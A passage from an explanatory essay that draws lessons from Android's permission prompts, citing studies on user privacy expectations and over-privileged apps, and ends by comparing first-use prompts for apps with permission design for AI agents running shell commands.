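Changing the timing therefore seems to have helped a great deal without adding any tiers. The 84% may be too favourable, because people answering a researcher's questions may think harder than someone trying to open a map. The same group had earlier estimated that first-use prompts failed to meet expectations more than half the time. The figures also measure agreement with users' privacy preferences, not harm.

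Asking for permission only on first use goes wrong when the circumstances change. A person may share their location to find a restaurant, and the app may later use the same permission for advertising. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of 36 people, found that participants considered over a third of requests invasive. Their decisions depended partly on whether they understood why the app needed the data. This supports the microbiologists' lesson that risk depends on how something is used as well as what it is.

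The problem with suppliers also occurs on Android. According to the 2015 study, earlier research had found that about a third of the apps tested had more permissions than they needed. Years later, *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reported interviews with 19 developers, some of whom still asked for too much because they misunderstood what a permission covered or what an outside code library required. Clearer definitions might have corrected those requests.

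Android's most encouraging lesson is that a designer can improve a permission system a lot without adding tiers, by asking less often and at a better moment. But its first-use prompt probably suits agents less well than apps, because an app that uses the camera today will usually use it for much the same purpose tomorrow, while an agent's second shell command may have nothing in common with its first.
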